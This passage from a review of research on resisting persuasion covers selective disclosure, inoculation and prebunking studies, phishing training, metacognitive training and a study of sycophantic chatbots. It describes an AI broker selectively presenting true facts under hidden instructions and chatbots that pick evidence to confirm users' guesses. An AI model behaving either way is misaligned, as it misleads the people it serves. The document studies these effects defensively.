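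Telling her more about flattery wouldn't help with this, because she has already noticed it. She might do better to keep the feeling out of the decision, for example by writing down before the call that she will choose the fund with the best expected return after fees. She could then follow that rule however much she likes the broker.

### A persuader that tells only the truth

The hardest case for persuasion knowledge is a broker who states only true facts and omits those that count against his fund. An investor could check every line of the conversation against a list of manipulative tactics and find no match.

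The model is still of some use here because it also covers motives. If she knows that the broker earns more from one fund, she can infer that he has probably been selective with his facts, even though she couldn't tell this from any single sentence.

Suppose there are ten facts to know about any fund. Seven of them are favourable if the fund is good, and four if it is bad. The investor starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. The broker then tells her four true facts, all favourable. If he had picked them at random, the chances of getting four favourable ones would be:

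good fund: 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 = 1/6

bad fund: 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8 × 1/7 = 1/210

The first chance is 35 times the second, so she should now be about 97% sure that the fund is good. But a broker who mentions only favourable facts could find four of them whether or not the fund is good. If she knows that he does this, the four facts are not evidence either way, and she should stay at 50%. The facts are true in both cases, and her estimate differs only because she understands how he chose them.

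She can then ask for a fifth favourable fact, which the bad fund doesn't have. Economists developed a general version of this argument in the early 1980s. If a buyer knows what a seller could reveal, can check it, and assumes the worst about anything left out, sellers with something good to reveal will reveal it, and the buyer can infer that those who stay silent have nothing good to show.

The argument depends on her knowing how many facts there are. Suppose there are 200, and 40% are favourable even for the bad fund. An AI could then offer 80 favourable facts without lying, which is more than enough to fill a long conversation. She would learn nothing by asking for one more. To interpret the list, she would need to know roughly how long a good fund's list would be, or which missing facts matter most, and both are topic knowledge.

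She also can't tell which brokers to trust just from knowing about selection. An honest broker who thinks a fund is best for her will probably start with its advantages too, so if she treats one-sidedness as proof of bad faith, she will reject both him and the dishonest broker. The two differ in their motives, and an AI's motive may lie in instructions that she can't see, as in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment. A label on the AI might remind her that it could have a hidden motive, but she still wouldn't know which fund the motive favours.

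A more useful habit is to ask every broker for the same few figures about every fund, including its fee and its chance of paying off, and to compare the funds herself. Then it matters much less which facts the broker prefers to mention. But she has to know which figures to ask for and how to combine them.

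## Inoculation and practice against weakened attacks

Practising against a broker who tricks her would give the investor a mild dose of the deception she has to resist. William McGuire built a theory of resistance on this idea in 1961. He suspected that even a moderately good argument could shake beliefs that people hold firmly but have never had to defend, such as the value of brushing their teeth.

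### How inoculation is supposed to work

Suppose someone has always believed that brushing is good for her teeth. Inoculation starts with a threat, which in this theory means making her realise that her belief is open to attack. She then reads a weak argument against it, such as that brushing wears away the enamel, followed by a rebuttal, which in some versions she writes herself. When she later meets a stronger attack, she should have some answers ready and be motivated to look for more.

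McGuire compared this with a "supportive defence", in which people read only arguments for what they already believed. The later attack persuaded them more easily than it did inoculated people, presumably because they had no reason to prepare for it. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, covering about 50 years of experiments, confirmed that inoculation works better than reassurance. Compared with no preparation, inoculation had an effect of about d = 0.43, slightly larger than the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for a simple warning, though the two figures come from different experiments.

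Banas and Rains found less support for McGuire's explanation. If threat motivates people to prepare, a more threatening treatment should protect them better, but resistance didn't increase significantly with threat. Resistance also didn't depend on how much people cared about the issue.

Inoculation can also protect people against arguments that the treatment never mentioned, an effect that *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) calls "umbrella protection". This could help against an AI that can produce dozens of arguments in one conversation, since no course could rebut them all in advance. But people who resist arguments they have never examined may resist good ones as well as bad ones. This hardly mattered in McGuire's experiments, because the beliefs he protected were mostly true.

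### Inoculating against a claim or a technique

A course can inoculate the investor against a specific claim, such as "funds with higher fees earn higher returns", by showing her the claim and what is wrong with it. It can also inoculate her against a technique, such as false urgency, by showing her examples, which may be unrelated to investing.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculation against specific claims just before the 2024 US presidential election. ("Prebunking" means rebutting a falsehood before people encounter it.) The researchers assigned 5,432 registered voters to read AI-written material that either rebutted election rumours or covered a neutral topic, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles containing rumours, for example that thousands of dead people were on New Mexico's voter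 rolls. The voters who had read the rebuttals were less confident in the rumours, both immediately and in a follow-up after the election. They also became less confident in rumours that their own material hadn't covered.

This kind of inoculation requires someone to know in advance which claims are coming and which are false. That is feasible for election rumours, which tend to recur, but much harder for a private conversation in which an AI improvises its arguments. Inoculation against a technique doesn't require anyone to predict the claims, and it can help people who have no opinion to defend yet, like the investor choosing between three funds. But it can work only if the persuader uses that technique.

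### Games and videos

*Bad News*, a game that takes about 15 minutes, teaches manipulation techniques by having people use them. The player runs a fake news operation and chooses which stories to post, trying to attract followers without losing credibility. She loses if her credibility falls to zero. She earns a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, works almost the same way but covers only three techniques.

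Watching a video takes less effort. In a field study published in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues used YouTube ads to show inoculation videos to Americans who watched political news. Komissarov reports that the 90-second videos reached about 5.4 million users at roughly five cents a view. Within 24 hours, some viewers saw a quiz question about which technique their video had covered. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that viewers recognised the technique about 5% to 10% more often than a control group.

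That gain could be worth having when Google shows the videos to hundreds of millions of people, as it has since done. It's small for one investor, and recognising a technique in a quiz the next day is much easier than noticing it during a sales call.

Van der Linden and colleagues reported a much larger effect in their own test on Instagram. They made a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, with the fake headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", and aimed it at 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. One to ten days later, users could answer a poll about which of two techniques another made-up headline used.

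| | Saw the video | Control | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poll (403 answers in each group) | 59.6% | 38.2% | 21.4 |
| Five months later (244 and 432 answers) | 66.4% | 44.0% | 22.2 |

The difference is large for such a short video, but some of it may come from who answered. Instagram didn't let the researchers assign users to groups purely at random, and only people who had watched at least half of the video counted as treated. To collect 403 answers, the researchers targeted 188,137 people in the control group but only 45,285 in the treated group. The treated users were evidently much more willing to engage with this kind of content, and might have done better on the poll even without the video. That willingness could also explain why they were about three times as likely to click on a link to learn more.

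The control group's score is also odd because it was well below chance. With two options, people who guess should be right half the time, so something about the headline must have drawn most of the group to the wrong answer. The video raised scores to slightly above chance. The only headline in the poll was manipulative, so anyone who had learned to answer "emotional manipulation" every time would have got it right.

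### Does inoculation improve judgement?

In the first large study of *Bad News*, more than 14,000 players rated the reliability of three fake and two true news items before and after the game. Their ratings of the fake items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while their ratings of the true ones changed by at most 0.04. The game appeared to work as intended, reducing belief in falsehoods without reducing belief in the truth.

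But the two true items were major news stories that most players had probably already heard. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that players rated them close to the top of the scale before the game started. A player who has become more suspicious of everything will still believe a story she knows to be true, so her new suspicion will show up only in her ratings of the fakes, where it looks like better judgement.

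Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed this study and four other papers on the two games. They measured discrimination with the "area under the curve", or AUC, which makes fewer assumptions than d′ and uses the whole rating scale. The AUC is the chance that a player rated a randomly chosen true item as more reliable than a randomly chosen fake one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. They measured response bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher number means a stronger tendency to call news false.

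Four of the experiments compared players with a control group. Basol and colleagues ran one on *Bad News* in 2020 and one on *Go Viral!* in 2021, and Maertens and colleagues ran two on *Bad News* in 2021.

| Experiment | Group | People | AUC, before → after | Bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basol, 2020 | Game | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| | Control | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
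| Maertens, first | Game | 58 | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| | Control | 60 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| Maertens, second | Game | 54 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| | Control | 56 | 0.71 → 0.71 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| Basol, 2021 | Game | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| | Control | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

In all four experiments, players became clearly more inclined to call news false. Their ability to tell true news from false, measured by AUC, rose significantly only in the *Go Viral!* experiment, where it also rose in the control group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games make people more sceptical without improving this ability, and might do harm by lowering trust in legitimate news.

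Discrimination may have improved slightly, though. In every experiment in the table, the players' AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03 more than the control group's. Groups of 50 to 150 people are too small to distinguish gains of this size from chance, but the direction is consistent. If the gain is real, then out of every 100 pairs of true and fake items, a player would rank one to three more pairs correctly after the game.

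A small gain like this could appear in a larger analysis, which may partly explain why Simchon and colleagues found that both games and videos improved discrimination in their 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Their finding that response bias didn't rise is harder to reconcile with the table.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, an outside assessment of the dispute, Stafford praises the openness of this analysis but cautions that all 33 experiments came from the research group that developed these inoculations. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't make the conclusion any safer. This worry is reasonable because in the first *Bad News* study, the researchers wrote the fake items themselves to illustrate techniques from the game. Players might get better at spotting textbook examples but not ordinary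 misinformation.

Independent researchers have mostly reached the same conclusions as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that players became readier to judge information false but improved little, if at all, at telling true from false. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people, making it nearly as large as the analysis by Simchon and colleagues. It contradicts their analysis on both points, finding that inoculation made people readier to judge information false and no better at telling true from false.

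An earlier meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, supported inoculation, but only 12 of its 42 studies reported how well people told true information from false. Seabrooke and colleagues add that, in the studies included in both this meta-analysis and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, inoculation mostly made real news seem less credible too.

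The most impressive result for *Bad News* came from India, where 1,002 people improved their discrimination by a d of 0.45. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Even the participants who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve, so the order can't fully explain the earlier result. By a rough calculation, the new study rules out an improvement much above a d of 0.2, but not a smaller one.

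Overall, the games make many people more suspicious and may make them slightly better judges. Some other inoculations may be more precise. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy made people a little better at recognising false claims against climate action (an effect of 0.11) without meaningfully changing how they judged true ones. The effect is tiny, but it shows that extra suspicion isn't inevitable.

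Seabrooke and colleagues suggest some reasons why *Bad News* does so little to improve discrimination between true and fake news. The game teaches people a lot about fake news and almost nothing about recognising true news. The techniques it covers also aren't unique to fake news, since reputable newspapers published highly polarised coverage of COVID-19. And people often judge headlines quite well by intuition, which a list of explicit rules may not improve. Seabrooke and colleagues think practising on many examples with feedback might work better. When other researchers added feedback exercises to the game, discrimination did improve, but by a d of only 0.06 in the largest experiment.

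In the analysis of 30 experiments, paying people to be accurate worked better, improving discrimination without making them more suspicious. Being offered money doesn't teach people anything about the news, so they must already have had some ability that they weren't using. The investor already has a strong incentive because her own money is at stake, so she may start out closer to her best than someone rating headlines for a small fee. That would leave less for a course to improve.

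### How long protection lasts

Banas and Rains found that inoculation worked about as well after a moderate delay as immediately, then weakened after about two weeks. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published five longitudinal experiments with 11,759 people, which compared written messages, videos and games. The messages and videos could still be effective after a month, but the game's effect seemed to fade faster.

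Resistance seems to fade mainly because people forget the inoculation. Those who remembered more of it kept more of their resistance, and "booster" treatments designed to refresh their memory slowed the decline. A reminder therefore doesn't have to frighten people again. A short refresher every few weeks would probably protect the investor better than a single long course.

Van der Linden and colleagues note that short inoculations against a single tactic last longer than complex ones because they are easier to remember. This might help explain why the effect of their Instagram video was no smaller after five months, although the people who answered the second poll may also have been unusually interested in the subject. It also makes courses hard to design. People will remember a lesson on one tactic, but a persuader can use a different one. If the lesson covers twenty, they will have forgotten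 most of it by the time they need it.

It also matters which effects of the training last. In the table, the "after" figures for the first of the 2021 experiments by Maertens and colleagues are averages over several tests, and they show a lasting rise in suspicion but no change in discrimination. The analysis of 30 experiments is slightly more hopeful, since discrimination was better three to four weeks after the training, but people were also readier to call things false. A booster that refreshes someone's memory of manipulative techniques might renew both the better discrimination and the greater readiness to call things false.

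### Arguing with a chatbot

A conversation with an AI is very different from a page of headlines, so it makes sense to practise in conversation. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built Forty, a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for this purpose. Forty starts by disagreeing with something the user correctly believes, such as that exercise is good for mental health. It then brings up common misconceptions and guides the user to refute them in her own words.

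The analysis included 61 people, who each completed four lessons on different topics. They argued with Forty in one lesson, wrote rebuttals to four misconceptions in another, read an essay supporting the true belief in a third, and had no preparation in the remaining one. Each lesson ended with an attack, a polished five-paragraph essay that used misleading citations to argue against the true belief. People rated their certainty on a 15-point scale before the preparation, after it, and after the attack.

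| Preparation | Change in certainty during the attack | Change over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing with Forty | −0.50 | −1.35 |
| Writing rebuttals | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Reading a supportive essay | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 |

In the middle column, arguing with Forty has by far the best result, and it differed significantly from no preparation (p = 0.001). But an overall test found no significant difference among the four conditions (p = 0.09). Over the whole lesson, people who had only read an essay lost the least certainty, though no two conditions differed significantly.

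Szabó and colleagues also report that the chatbot Forty did significantly better than reading or writing once they adjusted for how easily each person was persuaded. They compared each person's result in every condition with the same person's result without preparation. This adjustment shouldn't change the differences between conditions. If a person's certainty falls by 2 points with no preparation, 1.5 after reading and 0.5 after using Forty, the gap between reading and Forty is 1 point, and it stays 1 point when both are measured from the 2-point fall. Yet the p-value for this comparison went from 0.07 to 0.004. The most likely explanation is that the researchers excluded extreme scores before each analysis, and different scores counted as extreme after the adjustment.

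In a further analysis that allowed for differences between people and topics, Forty reduced the loss of certainty by only 0.32 points and reading by 0.45, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The idea remains promising, but the experiment gives little reason to think that arguing with a chatbot protects people better than reading does. Linegar and colleagues also found that a chatbot and a plain article with the same content reduced belief in election rumours by similar amounts, although only 10% of participants were assigned to articles, so the study could have missed a small difference.

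The most plausible benefit of practising with a chatbot is that people get used to answering back while someone is pressing them. Neither study tested this, because the attacks in both were written texts that participants could read at their own pace. In Szabó's experiment, the attacks also came straight after the preparation, so the experiment can't show whether any benefit lasted.

### Phishing emails at a hospital

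Companies have for years given their staff a kind of inoculation called embedded training. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. In embedded training, an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks sees a short lesson instead. This has the main ingredients of McGuire's treatment, since the employee meets a harmless version of the attack, discovers that she is vulnerable, and learns how to resist the next one. It also resembles the experiment by Sagarin and colleagues in which students learned most after seeing that a fake authority had fooled them.

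Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report a randomised trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months, and also looked at the mandatory annual cybersecurity course. The trial is especially useful because it measured what people did during an ordinary working day, when they weren't expecting a test.

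The annual course made no detectable difference. Mirian told KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025) that someone who had just taken it was "just as likely to click" as someone who had taken it up to a year earlier. If the course had worked but people had gradually forgotten it, those who had taken it recently should have clicked less often. So forgetting can't be the main problem, unless people forgot the course almost at once.

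Embedded training did little better. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* puts the overall reduction at 1.7%. KPBS reports that some trained employees were slightly less likely to click than untrained ones, while others were more likely.

One reason is that employees hardly looked at the lessons. HR Dive reports that about 75% spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about what attentive people could learn, but good evidence about what happens when an organisation relies on training in practice. Unlike a nurse who clicks on a link between patients, participants in most laboratory studies have set aside 15 minutes to play a game.

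Over the trial's eight months, 56% of employees clicked on at least one malicious link, and one person fell for every test, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*. If everyone were equally likely to click, a chance of about 8% per email would lead 56% to click at least once in ten emails. Lowering that chance by 1.7 percentage points would still leave 48% clicking at least once. A modest improvement in resistance to each attempt therefore gives much less protection than it seems to when an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

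Phishing is harder to resist than AI persuasion in some ways and easier in others. A phishing email can reach someone who is busy and not thinking about security, whereas the investor knows she is making a financial decision and can take her time, so she should find it easier to stay alert. But a phishing email often has something checkable wrong with it, such as a strange address. Its text is also fixed, while the AI broker can answer the investor's doubts when she hesitates.

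## Metacognitive practice

Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Monitoring is keeping track of how well the thinking is going. For example, an investor talking to an AI broker might realise halfway through an explanation of fees that she has stopped following it. Control is acting on what she notices, such as by asking the broker to start again or ending the call to look up the figures. She needs monitoring because she has to notice a doubt before she can question the broker about it, and because she could otherwise spend an hour checking claims she had already understood. She also needs control, since she could sense that a figure was wrong and sign anyway.

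### Measuring whether confidence tracks accuracy

Researchers measure monitoring by asking people questions with known answers and having them rate their confidence in each answer. Suppose the investor judges ten claims about funds and gets seven right. The table shows three ways she might have rated her confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between her confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

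| Confidence in her answers | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 90% | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% when right, 50% when wrong | 78% | 0.08 |

In the first row she is overconfident, which researchers call metacognitive bias. In the second row her average confidence is exactly right, but it never changes, so it can't help her decide which claims to check. In the third row she is still slightly overconfident, but she knows where her mistakes are likely to be. This ability to tell her right answers from her wrong ones is called metacognitive sensitivity, and it would help her most on a call.

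People usually find it easier to spot their mistakes on tasks they are good at, so researchers often divide sensitivity by performance to get metacognitive efficiency, or meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well someone does the task, and meta-d′ is the d′ one would expect from how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that her confidence reflects all the information that went into her answers, and a lower ratio means that it reflects only some of it. Ratios slightly above 1 also occur, for instance when people realise just after answering that they have made a mistake.

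### Practice with feedback

The obvious way to improve is to practise rating one's confidence and check the ratings against the results. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) had 61 people judge which of two images was brighter, over eight sessions of 270 judgements each. One group earned points when their confidence matched their accuracy, and the other earned points for correct judgements. Afterwards, the first group's confidence matched their accuracy better, although they were no better at the task. The improvement carried over to a memory test for which they had received no feedback. This is encouraging for the investor, who can't practise on the exact claims a broker will make.

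But Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, found that people could score better in the training just by avoiding low confidence ratings. In the session before the training, the scale ran from "very low" to "very high". During the training, the lowest rating meant certainty of being wrong. Someone guessing between two images is right half the time, so she would score 0.50 out of 1 on average if she always chose the lowest rating, and 0.72 if she always chose the next one up. The first session also offered no reward for accurate ratings, and rewards alone can raise confidence.

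The timing supports this explanation. Confidence jumped as soon as the training started, and the trained group's efficiency improved no more than the control group's between the first and last training sessions. But Carpenter and colleagues had found in simulations that an increase in confidence alone would lower efficiency rather than raise it. Rouy and colleagues reply that people may find it easier to use two ratings consistently than four, which could raise measured efficiency without improving self-knowledge.

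They then repeated the training with the same rewards and scale throughout. The results were at least five times more likely if the training had no effect than if it had one. However, they trained only 18 participants and compared them with the control group from the original study, so a small benefit remains possible.

Other kinds of training look better on average. *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues) combined 46 articles covering 5,618 people and found an overall effect of g = 0.585. This average includes studies of school lessons in mathematics and reading, and results from questionnaires on which people described their own metacognition. The effect was 0.627 on questionnaires and similar scales but only 0.327 on metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell when one is wrong.

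Feedback is also hard to get outside a laboratory. A weather forecaster learns every day whether it rained, but the investor may wait years to see how a fund performs, and even then a bad choice can do well by luck. She would have to practise on questions with quick, clear answers and hope that the skill carried over.

### Meditation and self-knowledge

Meditators spend many hours observing their own minds, so meditation might improve monitoring without any feedback. Baird, Mrazek and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-Specific Enhancement of Metacognitive Ability Following Meditation Training*, randomly assigned 50 students to a two-week course in either meditation or nutrition. Both courses met four times a week for 45 minutes, and the researchers presented both as ways to improve mental performance, so the students had similar expectations. The meditators became better at knowing when their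 answers on a word-recognition test were right, although their memory stayed the same. They didn't become better at judging their answers on a visual task.

In *Meditation focused on self-observation of the body impairs metacognitive efficiency*, Schmidt, Reyes and colleagues (2019) tested which part of meditation affects metacognitive efficiency. They gave 27 beginners eight weekly sessions of attending either to their thoughts or to their bodies. Efficiency rose from 1.03 to 1.15 in the thoughts group, which could be chance, and fell from 1.10 to 0.93 in the body group, a statistically significant drop. This is possibly because practising attention to the body draws attention away from one's reasoning. The study is weak evidence that meditation does harm, since each group had only about a dozen people and there was no control group that didn't meditate. It does suggest that body scans and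 exercises in watching one's thoughts may not be interchangeable.

Longer practice hasn't produced clearer benefits. In *Longitudinal Evidence for Differential Plasticity of Cognitive Functions*, Böckler and Singer (2022) found that during nine months of mental training, working memory improved after the attention exercises but metacognition didn't change. They tested metacognition on perceptual tasks, so this agrees with Baird's visual result and doesn't contradict Baird's memory result. In *Mindfulness Experience and Metacognitive Monitoring in Young Meditation Practitioners*, Bryce, Neuenschwander and Eberhart tested memory for locations on a screen and found no difference in monitoring between 61 meditators and 63 other people.

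The meditators in that comparison rated themselves as more mindful, and Schmidt's participants felt more mindful after their eight weeks, but neither group had become measurably better at judging its own answers.

Meditation might still help people question a first impression. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses problems whose obvious answer is wrong. *Mindfulness-based stress reduction is linked with an improved Cognitive Reflection Test score* reports better scores after a course lasting several weeks, although an earlier study found no effect from a brief exercise.

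### Habits for questioning a conclusion

Other trainings focus on control, giving people something specific to do before they settle on an answer. One of the oldest techniques is considering the opposite. In a 1984 study by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about research on whether it deters murder. People normally find fault with studies that contradict their views and accept ones that support them. Participants showed less of this bias when they were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Telling them to be fair and unbiased didn't help.

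The difference between those two instructions is useful for designing a course. Most people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing to change. Asking themselves the question about opposite results can show them when they aren't. But the researchers gave the instruction in the same session as the reading, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would remember to ask the question a month later.

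Accuracy prompts are an even lighter intervention that reminds people to think about whether something is true, for example by asking them to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline. In 2022 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand combined 20 experiments with 26,863 people and found that prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% compared with a control group, with little effect on true ones. Prompts therefore improve discernment slightly, without the general suspicion that some inoculation games produce. However, they rely on judgement that people already have, and somebody has to deliver them at the right moment, which an AI broker trying to sell a poor fund won't do.

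Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched professional fact-checkers, historians and Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and study it, and its polished appearance often misled them. The fact-checkers relied less on judging the content. They soon left the page and searched for what other sources said about the organisation behind it. In a later study of 499 high-school students, Wineburg, McGrew and others taught this "lateral reading" in six lessons, and the students who had the lessons improved more than the rest.

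For the investor, lateral reading would mean looking up the fund's fee in its official documents while the broker is still talking, instead of judging 37 claims by how convincing they sound. This can go wrong when people don't find good sources. In five experiments that Kevin Aslett and colleagues published in 2024, searching online to evaluate false news stories made people more likely to believe them, apparently in part because of low-quality search results.

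More ambitious training targets several biases at once. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments comparing a video about common biases with a detective game in which players made biased decisions and learned how to avoid them. The second experiment covered anchoring (being pulled towards a number mentioned earlier), projection (assuming that others think as one does) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks). The game reduced these biases by 32% immediately and 24% over the long term, compared with 25% and 19% for the video, according to Cass Business School's *Video Games That Can Improve Your Decision Making in a Single Visit*. In the first experiment, which covered three other biases, the video reduced bias by about 19% immediately and 20% later, according to Medical Xpress (2016).

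These effects are large and lasting for a single session, but the researchers measured them with tests of bias, and people taking such a test may realise that they should look for a trick. To avoid this problem, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, hid the test in a business case. They gave 290 graduate students one training session, which the timetable placed either before or after each student's work on the case. Nobody told the students that the two were related.

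The students had to decide whether a racing team should compete, in a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Trained students were 19% less likely to choose to race, the inferior option. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* puts the reduction at 29%. The benefit was about as large after 43 days or more as after 11. Trained students also wrote fewer statements in favour of racing.

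This is the best evidence that a general habit of questioning one's conclusions can persist outside the lesson. The task also resembles the investor's problem. Before the real launch, engineers looked only at the temperatures of flights on which rubber seals had been damaged, and saw no clear pattern. The danger of cold weather became obvious only when people added the flights with no damage. But nobody was trying to mislead the students, and they could study a fixed document for as long as the class allowed.

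### Looking inward for bias

A habit of questioning one's conclusions works only if one thinks they need questioning. In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described the bias blind spot, which is people's tendency to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. (The third-person effect is a similar belief about the influence of messages.)

Pronin attributes it to an "introspection illusion". People judge someone else's bias by what that person does, but judge their own by searching their thoughts and motives. Most biases don't show up there, so people find nothing and conclude that they are unbiased. If the investor asks herself whether the broker's friendliness affected her decision, she might remember thinking only about returns and feel reassured, but she would probably remember the same thing if it had affected her.

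Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who did better on measures of thinking ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. They also found that people who thought themselves less biased than others were not. Careful thinkers may therefore be especially unlikely to believe they need an outside check.

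Training can reduce the blind spot. The first of the Morewedge games covered it along with two other biases, and reduced it for up to three months. In research by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, people who first read about how little introspection reveals no longer claimed to be less biased than others. But people can admit they are probably biased without knowing which of their beliefs are wrong. A written record would help the investor more. If she writes down her ranking of the three funds before the call and again afterwards, she can see whether it has moved towards the broker's fund without relying on her memory.

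Some training tries to change how people interpret the feeling that a claim is easy to take in. Claims that are familiar or easy to read tend to feel true, and AI systems write very smoothly. According to *Knowing Ourselves Together*, training can teach people to treat that ease as a sign that a claim is untrue. This would lead them to wrongly doubt an honest adviser who explains things clearly, and researchers still need to test how long the effect lasts.

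### When the evidence fits too well

Metacognitive training assumes that a mistake comes with some warning, such as a feeling of doubt or a conclusion that fails a test. An AI can remove that warning by choosing evidence to suit the user. Unlike a dishonest broker, who picks facts that favour his fund, a sycophantic chatbot picks facts that favour what the user already thinks, and it can do this without any plan to mislead her.

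Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this would mislead even a perfect reasoner who didn't know how the AI chose its evidence. Their example is psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to discover the rule behind them.

Suppose the investor considers only two rules equally likely: "even numbers going up in twos" and "any even numbers in rising order". The second is correct. If the numbers can't go above 20, 8 sets of three fit the narrow rule and 120 fit the wide one. She mentions the narrow rule to a chatbot, which offers another example, 8-10-12. If she thinks the chatbot picked it at random from all the sets that obey the true rule, she calculates:

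chance of 8-10-12 under the narrow rule: 1/8

chance of 8-10-12 under the wide rule: 1/120

The example is 15 times as likely under the narrow rule, so her confidence in it rises from 50% to 94%. A second example of the same kind raises it to 99.6%. Both examples are true and her arithmetic is correct. But the chatbot chose them to fit her guess and would have offered them under either rule, so her confidence should have stayed at 50%. A random example from the wide rule would have disproved her guess 14 times out of 15.

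Suppose that many people do the same, but half of them guess the wide rule instead. The chatbot gives that half random examples of the wide rule. Fourteen out of 15 of them see an example that rules out the narrow rule, and the other one sees something like 8-10-12 and becomes 94% sure of the narrow rule. Across everyone, the average belief in the narrow rule is still exactly 50%. Each person has become more certain, but the group is no closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of possible rules.

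They then tested the idea on 557 people, who discussed the puzzle with GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even, in any order. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and the AI supplied new examples between rounds.

| The AI's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
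| The chatbot's ordinary behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, the AI had instructions to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% found the rule.

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Random examples worked five times as well as the ordinary chatbot. They also worked better than examples that contradicted people's guesses, perhaps because an example like 2-8-14 contradicts the guess "going up in twos" but still lets people believe that the numbers must rise in equal steps.

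Most people who saw random examples still didn't find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, and many at least knew they hadn't found it. Their monitoring seems to have worked well once they had unbiased evidence. Better monitoring wouldn't have helped people who saw only confirming examples much, because those examples did look like good support.

The size of these differences is less certain. About 16% of the people who saw random examples didn't give a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. The puzzle also took about five minutes and had no stakes. Batista and Griffiths point out that people have stronger prior opinions about politics, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

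The investor can protect herself somewhat by controlling what she tells the AI. If she asks a chatbot to compare three funds before she mentions her favourite, it can't tailor the comparison to her preference. She can also ask for the strongest evidence against her choice. Both should help with a chatbot that is merely agreeable. If the AI has a hidden goal, she would still need evidence the AI didn't select.

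### Should careful thinkers be harder to persuade?

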